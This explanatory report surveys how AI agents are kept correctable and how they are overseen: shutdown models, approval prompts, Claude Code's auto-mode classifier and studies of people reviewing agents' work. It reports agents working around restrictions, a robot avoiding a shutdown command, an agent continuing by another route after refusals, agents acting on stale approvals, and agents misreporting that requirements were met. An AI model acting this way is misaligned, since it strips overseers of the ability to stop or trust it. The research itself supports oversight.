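Suppose the agent always waits for permission but can't tell the user which code it has. A user with version 1.0 would lose 1 point on average by agreeing, so they refuse, while a user with version 2.0 would gain 2 points on average, so they agree. This approach is worth 1 point on average. The agent and user do better if the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking, which loses a point at worst, and asks only about the version 2.0 code, which could crash the computer. That is worth (3 − 1 + 5) / 4, or 1.75 points.

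If the agent can tell the user which code it has, the user can refuse both bad combinations, and always asking is worth (3 + 5) / 4, or 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. An approval prompt that includes what the agent knows therefore helps the user decide and removes one of the agent's reasons for not asking.

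The best agent will defer to a user who knows everything it knows. But telling the user only somewhat more, or letting the two exchange a short message, can make the best agent defer less often, because it opens up new ways to divide the decisions between them. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less often. More information or communication never lowers the best score the pair can reach, but a designer who wants the agent to defer can't assume that every step towards a better-informed user will help.

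### Learning when to defer

These games last for one decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model a longer task in which an existing AI system proposes each action. At every step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study what would lead an agent to ask when nobody can force it to.

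Their main theorem concerns an agent that starts acting alone in a situation where it used to ask. If the change benefits the agent, it can't make the person worse off. The theorem needs two conditions:

- The game must have a shared score, called a potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's own return whenever that player changes policy.
- Apart from its effect on that score, the agent's switch from asking to acting must not make the person worse off.

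The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a large penalty for unsafe actions and a small one each time the agent asks or the person oversees. The theorem is then true almost by definition, because anything that raises the agent's reward also raises the person's. The hard part is specifying every unsafe action and getting the agent to actually pursue this reward.

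The guarantee can weaken quickly if the agent's and the person's rewards differ. Overman and Bayati prove that if each reward differs from a shared one by up to κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can cost the person at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and κ at 0.1, the limit is 40 points, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in their first experiment. This is a worst case, and when they gave the two players different costs in the experiment, the pair still learned to avoid every unsafe action.

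That experiment used a simulated map on which lava had appeared after the robot's training. The simulated overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so each intervention replaced the robot's move with a random safe one. At first, the two players asked or oversaw about half the time, and about 15% of actions were unsafe. After 2,500 rounds of training, no actions were unsafe, and by the end the intervention rate had fallen to 28%. The overseer was useful even without knowing the way, because the robot had learned where it needed oversight.

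In a second experiment, language models played both the agent and the person in 144 tasks involving tools such as email and smart locks. In one task, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without stating an amount or whether to buy or sell. The models learned to coordinate when the agent asked and the simulated person oversaw, mostly doing so only at the risky steps. No people took part, and the researchers had already marked which steps were risky. The results show that two models can learn to cooperate on oversight, but a tired person with forty approval requests might behave quite differently.

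### Serving what the user wants now

An agent can also have a reason to stop that doesn't depend on doubts about the action itself. In an essay on Arbital, a website of explanations about mathematics and AI safety, the researcher Paul Christiano describes "act-based" agents, which serve the user's short-term preferences about what the agent does. He includes agents that take the action the user would most approve of, would tell them to take, or would prefer them to take.

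Most people using an agent want to know what it is doing and to be able to stop it. An agent that serves this wish stops when told, even if it is 99% sure that booking the earlier flight would be better for the user, because its opinion about flights doesn't change the user's wish for it to stop.

Christiano argues that this approach tolerates errors. An agent needs only a vague understanding of people to work out that they don't want it to kill them. Many slightly wrong models of the user would still lead the agent to ask what to do and to avoid manipulation, so the user could correct the remaining errors.

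The approach works only if the agent keeps to fairly narrow preferences. A chess player may have preferences about the next move, keeping a bishop, winning the game and living a fulfilling life. Christiano is unsure where along this range the safety benefits end. A traveller may want the agent to stop, to save money and to arrive rested, and an agent that gave too much weight to arriving rested could find a reason not to stop.

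Act-based agents also have only as much foresight as their users. An agent that does what its user would tell it to do may buy separate tickets for connecting flights if the user doesn't know that a missed connection could leave them stranded. Christiano answers that people can get help from other AI systems, take days to assess a decision that an AI made in seconds, or delegate the judgment to people they trust. This may be realistic for one important purchase, but it seems less realistic for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

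Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote an influential 2015 paper on corrigibility, doubts that an agent that starts out roughly corrigible would fix its remaining errors. As Christiano reports the objection in a comment on the essay, a system that predicts what people would approve of might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility. It would then fill in its own, slightly wrong version of utility and choose an irreversible action, perhaps one that kills the user, because that action scored highest.

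Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, and that a capable system should easily notice the mistake. In another comment, Carey agrees that actions close to what people normally do would probably be acceptable. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action, instead of choosing among typical human actions, may find an extreme case in which its predictions are badly wrong.

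Christiano's reply seems strong for fatal actions but weaker for subtler ones. An agent needs little understanding of people to predict that they object to being killed, but it needs more to predict whether they would object to a prompt that leaves out the layover. Liang and colleagues' chatbot made a mistake of this subtler kind when it gave false information about products. An agent that seeks approval needs to take into account what the user would think of its method if they could see it.

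### Stopping as a rule

A designer can also require the agent to stop when told, regardless of what it calculates. Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper set out broad criteria for a corrigible agent. It should shut down on command, not deceive its operators, tend to repair broken safety measures, and create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) contrasts these criteria with a narrower version by Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

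*Revisiting the shutdown problem* changes this version in three ways. It covers any request to shut down, not only those made by pressing a button. It applies the requirement only in specified circumstances, which could exclude the toddler in the car. It also lets an agent encourage people to shut it down, which may be desirable if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

In Carey's example, the designer can hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command. The user can then recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. The nine working robots in ten earn 1 point and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the rule fails if the faulty robot can take a route on which it never receives the command. It takes that route, and the average is negative again. Similarly, a flight agent that always obeyed a "stop" button could complete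 the payment before the button appeared.

Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. If the reward is large, even working robots shut down and do nothing useful. Carey also tried utility indifference, which gives the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. In the simple version Carey tested, the robot accepted shutdown if avoiding the command would slightly reduce its reward, and avoided the command if doing so would slightly increase it.

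Even so, a rule can work when the agent's model of the user is wrong, as long as the part of the system that enforces it works. Carey suggests relying on one small component that people can check thoroughly, since nobody can check every assumption in an agent's model of human preferences.

The flight change gives a rough idea of when a rule that makes the agent defer is worthwhile. If users err 10% of the time and the agent is right to be 99% confident, the rule loses about $8 per decision. If the agent should be only 60% confident, the rule gains $66. The rule is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about an 11% chance that the agent's model is wrong in this way. The designer has to judge this chance, because an agent with the faulty model would calculate no benefit from the rule.

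### A company's draft rules

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, published in September 2026, takes the rule-based approach. The code would forbid the models to resist correction or shutdown and would treat any breach as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. A model that can't finish a task without breaking the code must leave the task unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*.

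Under such a code, an agent that needed permission to buy a ticket would have to let a good fare expire while the user slept. The draft also forbids models from widening a task beyond what someone has authorised. An agent asked only for a hotel would not be allowed to change the user's flight, however sure it was that the user would be pleased.

However, the code ranks the user's preferences last. A set of absolute constraints comes first, such as a ban on helping with weapons of mass harm, followed by the policies of the operator, the business that deploys the model. Corrigibility to the operator can therefore differ from corrigibility to the user. For example, an airline's booking agent might follow the airline's policy on which fares to show, even if the passenger wants to see them all.

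NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives can't by themselves ensure that a model follows them. Microsoft does not present the code as a description of how its models behave, and it had not used the draft in training when it published it. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week public consultation and use it to guide model development from 2027.

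Models already sometimes act against written rules. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their agents had worked around restrictions. An agent can do this without calculating the value of an off switch. Training that rewards finished tasks could teach it to treat restrictions as obstacles, whatever its instructions say about human control.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to govern AI agents, concludes that no mechanism inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop. It recommends limiting the agent's permissions in advance and using outside controls that work without its cooperation. If an agent is booking flights, for example, the user's bank could refuse any payment the user had not confirmed. The agent would then need the user's approval even if it was certain that the user was wrong.

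## Approving actions and plans before they run

An approval step is a point at which an agent must wait for permission before an action takes effect. For example, if a user's bank refuses any payment the user hasn't confirmed, an agent can't buy a ticket until the user confirms the payment. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval steps in 15 of the 21 deployed systems they examined. How much a step protects the user depends on easily overlooked details, such as what the prompt leaves out and how long an approval lasts.

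### What triggers a prompt and what it shows

Some agents ask before almost any action that could change something. Wang and colleagues report that others ask only when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns, seems risky enough, or would leave a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can do little damage. A travel-booking agent can search for fares without asking, but it should ask before paying and before entering a passport number on an unfamiliar site, because nobody can take back that disclosure.

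The most common kind of prompt shows a raw command on one line, and some show only a question like "Allow this action?" Even someone who understands the command may not know what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another the same command deletes the source code and its whole history, because a file in that project redefines what "clean" means.

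Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox first and records its effects. A language model compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When the researchers hid harmful code inside tools that a command would run, Caper let harm through in 7.8% of tasks, while each of six existing systems did so in at least 35%. Caper also blocked 1% of the matching harmless tasks.

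An agent can't rehearse a payment this way, because a rollback can't undo effects outside the sandbox. But it can go as far as the checkout page and show the user the final total. It may also have to work out consequences that no page displays. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a booking that would cost the customer $152 under a certificate's rules. The booking request doesn't contain that figure, so the paper's system asks the customer to approve the loss separately.

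For the flight, the prompt should say that the ticket is non-refundable, as well as listing both fares and their layovers.

### When the terms change

Suppose the user approves fare B at $1,350, and the price rises to $1,390 before the agent pays. The user has not agreed to the higher price. If the old approval still counted, an agent could get approval for one purchase and make a different one.

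In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais explains that under European payment law, a customer making a remote electronic payment must be told the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment is specific to both, so changing either makes it invalid. Gervais argues that approvals for agents should work the same way. The service that carries out the action should check it against what the person confirmed, and the approval screen should take its details from the data that service will use, not from the agent's description.

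Approval for a flight purchase has to cover the passenger, the flights, the dates and the refund terms, as well as the amount and payee. Otherwise, an agent could switch to a different flight on the same airline at the same price, and the purchase would still match the approval.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about mistakes of this kind, since fixed, in three real agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, it remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval when the action takes effect. Relying on the agent to notice a change seems unwise, since all five models tested mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions when nothing alerted them to the change, even when they could have looked it up.

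Strict matching can block a purchase the user still wants. The user who would pay $20 to avoid each hour of layover prefers B to A until B costs $1,540, so a $40 rise wouldn't change their mind. If they are asleep when the approval lapses, they may lose the fare. They could avoid this by approving "fare B, up to $1,400", which lets the agent accept a higher price but not choose another flight.

An approval should also expire after a set time and work only once. Otherwise, an agent whose payment timed out could reuse the approval to buy a second ticket.

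### What a refusal rules out

Suppose the user approves the ticket but refuses a $40 seat reservation. Under the standard in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), the agent must still buy the ticket but not the seat. Buying the seat and then getting a refund would violate the standard, because the refusal covers even effects that the agent later reverses.

The scope of a refusal can be unclear. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* One interviewee had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

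A user who rejects a fare might think the layover is too long, distrust the website, or no longer want to go. If the user can only answer "no", the agent might buy the same fare from another site. Offering the choices "not this fare", "not from this seller" and "don't buy anything" would prevent that and give the agent some information about what the user wants.

### Actions, plans and standing permissions

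Users can approve actions one at a time, approve a whole plan, or set a standing rule. Designers can also have the agent ask for approval only before actions it can't undo.

| Type of approval | What it might look like for the flight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | "Pay $1,350 for fare B" | The user may face too many prompts to read |
| Plan | "Find the cheapest flight with a layover under six hours, then buy it" | The user hasn't seen the ticket |
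| Standing permission | "Buy any flight under $1,500" | It allows fare A as well as fare B |
| Only what can't be undone | The agent searches freely and asks before paying | Someone has to judge correctly what can be undone |

Reviewing a plan lets the user correct the agent's understanding of the task before it does any work. *Human Reflection*, by the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes this design: the user comments on individual steps, and the agent revises the plan until the user approves it. The user who dislikes layovers might first mention them on seeing a plan that sorts flights only by price. CSIRO notes that several rounds of revision take time and that users' comments may be vague.

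A plan made before the agent searches for tickets can't specify which one it will buy, so the user still needs to approve the payment separately. Longer tasks may also need checks along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model for placing these checks, based on the time each one takes and the work the user would have to redo if a mistake went unnoticed. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

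Standing permissions are meant to settle decisions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested them with 113 people who don't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions over a day that included an airport trip. The day's tasks didn't call for seven of the actions, such as adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

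One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

| Approval design | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
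| Every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Participants set 81% of the rules to "ask", so the rules decided little in advance. When prompted, this group approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The experiment can't show why the rates differed. All three groups felt about equally in control.

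Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since a traveller offered $12 insurance may decide they want it. No real money was at stake, and the four categories were broad. A narrower rule, such as "allow payments up to $50 to airlines I've used before", might settle more decisions. Still, designers shouldn't assume users will set firm limits just because they can.

Users also need a way to withdraw permissions. In mid-2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, couldn't revoke its access to a folder within the app once they had granted it. Existing sessions kept the permission, though new ones started without it.

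Agents can prompt users less often by sorting actions by how easily they can be undone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run immediately and are logged. Medium-risk actions come with a notice and a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. Costly or irreversible actions wait for the user's approval. A travel-booking agent could search for fares under the first tier, place a free hold on one under the second, and buy a non-refundable ticket only under the third. The user may not see the notice in time, so the middle tier suits only actions whose mistakes the user could accept or fix later.

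### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to prompts as they become familiar, which researchers call approval fatigue. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people may be less careful than they suggest.

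An agent that learns from past choices could easily misread these approvals. If a user would have clicked yes whatever the prompt said, the click is no evidence of what they want. The agent therefore shouldn't treat fifty quick approvals of $1,000 flights as standing permission to buy more.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of plans, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

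Neither figure directly measures attention. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless. Plans give people more to disagree with, and Claude Code users ask for changes to a plan by answering "No, keep planning", so many of the 39% may be requests for revision. This still favours plans, because users are telling the agent things about the task that it had missed.

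Users' settings are clearer evidence that they found the prompts tiresome. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. So for many users, the realistic alternative to automated approval was little or no review.

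### How automated approval works

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most prompts with a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it sorts them:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run, because the user can review them later.
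3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step.

In Anthropic's tests, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier's miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

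In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user can unblock an action only by naming both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. This consent covers one action unless the user says otherwise. The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads the conversation each time, and a limit can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation, so a user who needs a firm guarantee has to write a rule.

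When the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. The decision returns to the person in several situations:

- After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return. It resumes when the user approves the action.
- A user can write a rule that certain actions always need their approval.
- A user can look through recently blocked actions and approve one for another try.
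- In a terminal, a command to delete something critical, such as the user's home folder, goes straight to the user. If they don't respond within two minutes, the software refuses it.

Some runs have no user present to ask. After repeated blocks in such a run, the agent keeps working without the blocked action.

### People against the automated check

Anthropic compared the check with human reviewers in a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

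The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, they would have caught only six more commands. But people who saw fewer prompts might have done better. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could be because testers who click quickly get through more prompts.

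Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model rated how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

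This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that mode's percentage would fall even if it were no safer.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to favour it. The testers also had little to lose, since the projects weren't their own. Developers protecting their own work would probably catch more than 13.6%, but they seem unlikely to reach 89% after dozens of routine prompts. The check's advantage on obviously dangerous commands is therefore probably real, even if the study exaggerates it.

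In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that the check is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the commands still got past it. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

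Less obvious dangers are harder to catch. Auto mode was one of the six systems that let harm through in at least 35% of Wu and colleagues' tasks with hidden harmful code. The researchers used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the product itself may perform differently, but a check that reads only the command would have the same difficulty.

The study also provides little evidence about actions that are harmless in general but wrong for a particular user. Anyone can see that deleting a live database is dangerous without knowing whose it is. But in the off-switch example, changing the user's flight had a 60% chance of gaining them $100 and a 40% chance of costing them $200, depending on whether they were free that morning. If the user approved every helpful change and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, asking them would lose them $9 on average. They would have to catch more than a quarter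 of the harmful changes for asking to be better than leaving the booking alone. A classifier can't make this decision for the user without information about their plans.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans, although the August data came only from Claude Code. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. This suits a coding task that the user can review later but is riskier when the agent is spending money.

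A check that tests only whether the user authorised an action would probably let the agent buy fare A, since the user asked for the cheapest ticket. It would block fare B if the agent had chosen it because of a guess about layovers. Both decisions match what the user said, but a user who dislikes layovers would still get the wrong ticket.

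## Monitoring agents and reviewing their finished work

A user who no longer approves each action can still set limits before the agent starts, plan the task with it, watch it work and review the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, identified these four kinds of oversight by interviewing 17 developers who regularly used coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study describes what some heavy users did with the agents of that time, but we can't tell from it how common each habit is.

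### Four kinds of oversight work

Some developers set limits by writing files of standing instructions or listing things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control either way, because agents sometimes ignored instructions. A user might set a spending cap for the flight and rule out separate tickets.

Developers planned with agents by drafting the approach together, questioning the agents' choices and splitting large tasks into pieces small enough to test. One developer learned to do this after an agent left alone made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the same project. Developers found it hard to know how much to spell out, because agents may miss requirements that developers take for granted, such as security.

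People seem to keep most of their influence in planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

The developers rarely watched agents work, and most never read an agent's reasoning as it appeared. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers could wait for the result because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Some developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Redirecting an agent partway through often failed, and one developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

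People have more reason to monitor agents on longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply, during which anyone monitoring it could have stopped it.

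The researchers also had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person who reviews only the finished work may therefore find a mistake that the agent has been building on for most of the task. The flight agent, for example, could make its mistake when it sorts the fares by price alone, well before it reaches the payment page.

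The developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight. One read and approved every line of code because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found it slow to read code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

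To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can examine everything an agent does. Some are safer than others. Passing tests are good evidence if the tests cover what matters, but a plan shows only what the agent intended. Trusting the agent on subjects unfamiliar to the reviewer seems the riskiest, because the reviewer is least able to notice mistakes there. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit".

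### How supervision changes with experience

Usage records cover far more people than interviews can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve actions one by one, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

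The agent can also pause to ask the person a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary of the findings. This suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some extent. The figures don't show whether it asked the right questions, and in HiL-Bench many of the agents' questions were irrelevant.

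These figures don't measure how good the oversight was, because they leave out the mistakes people missed. If the agent needed correcting in 10% of turns, a 9% interruption rate could mean that users caught nearly every problem, but if it needed correcting in 30%, they missed at least 70% of them.

Many interruptions had nothing to do with mistakes. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

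A low rate of intervention isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people may step in less when an agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The rise with experience has other possible causes too. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People who dislike working with agents probably stop before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

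Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run it and see whether it works. Booking a flight with an unwanted 20-hour layover, by contrast, produces no error message.

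### Checks that could not have found the defect

Experiments with planted mistakes can measure things that usage records can't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that the check didn't catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions and that code could pass it and still be wrong.

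Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), but the rate varied greatly between tasks. In one task, the program had to add up gym members' charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed this 75% of the time. In another, the program had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, and only one participant in 12 fixed this.

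Their confidence hardly changed. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged between 3.83 and 4.50 on every task, including 4.08 for the timetable. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect.

Most had tried to check the code. The table shows how far they got in each of the 71 cases.

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
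| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Found the defect with a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect without a targeted test | 2 |

The largest group of failures came from checks that could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the problem with refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

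The same thing can happen when someone reviews a flight booking. A user might check the passenger's name, the date and the price, and find all three correct even if the agent wrongly assumed that the user doesn't mind layovers. To find that mistake, the user has to look at the connecting flights.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen which of their first three programs were correct. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but their checks more often revealed the defect, and they were better at recognising it. Seeing their own mistakes may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the improvement.

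An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a person supervising a mostly reliable agent would spend most of the time in the less careful state.

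Beginner programmers fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, so the habits that Anthropic observed in its experienced users may come more from trust than from skill at finding mistakes.

Typing was a poor sign of attention. When participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% when they missed one. They also took longer, about 11 minutes instead of 6. Measuring oversight by clicks and messages could therefore make a product's most careful users look the least engaged.

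The 39% figure applies only to these defects, and another set of tasks could have given a much higher or lower rate. Participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more carefully if the task had mattered.

### A clearer display that raised confidence

Improving how an agent presents its work can help reviewers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

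In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it as they liked. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed, and none of them got to the right answer. Participants found the list of steps long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

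Nobody had told the agent where the family lived, which affects the price. This is the same kind of gap as the missing information about layovers. The agent assumed the family didn't live in Washington State without drawing attention to its guess, and only two people noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task:

| Summary | Wrong answers participants identified | Average time per answer |
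|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Written explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, much like the developers who judged an agent's work by its plan. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a misread price.

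For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant screenshot or text. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with a version of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

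| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people somewhat faster, but they accepted just as many wrong answers. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display. People who accepted a wrong answer also became more confident that it was right.

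The tick marks may be one reason. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Reviewers saw the agent's claims presented more neatly, but not independently checked.

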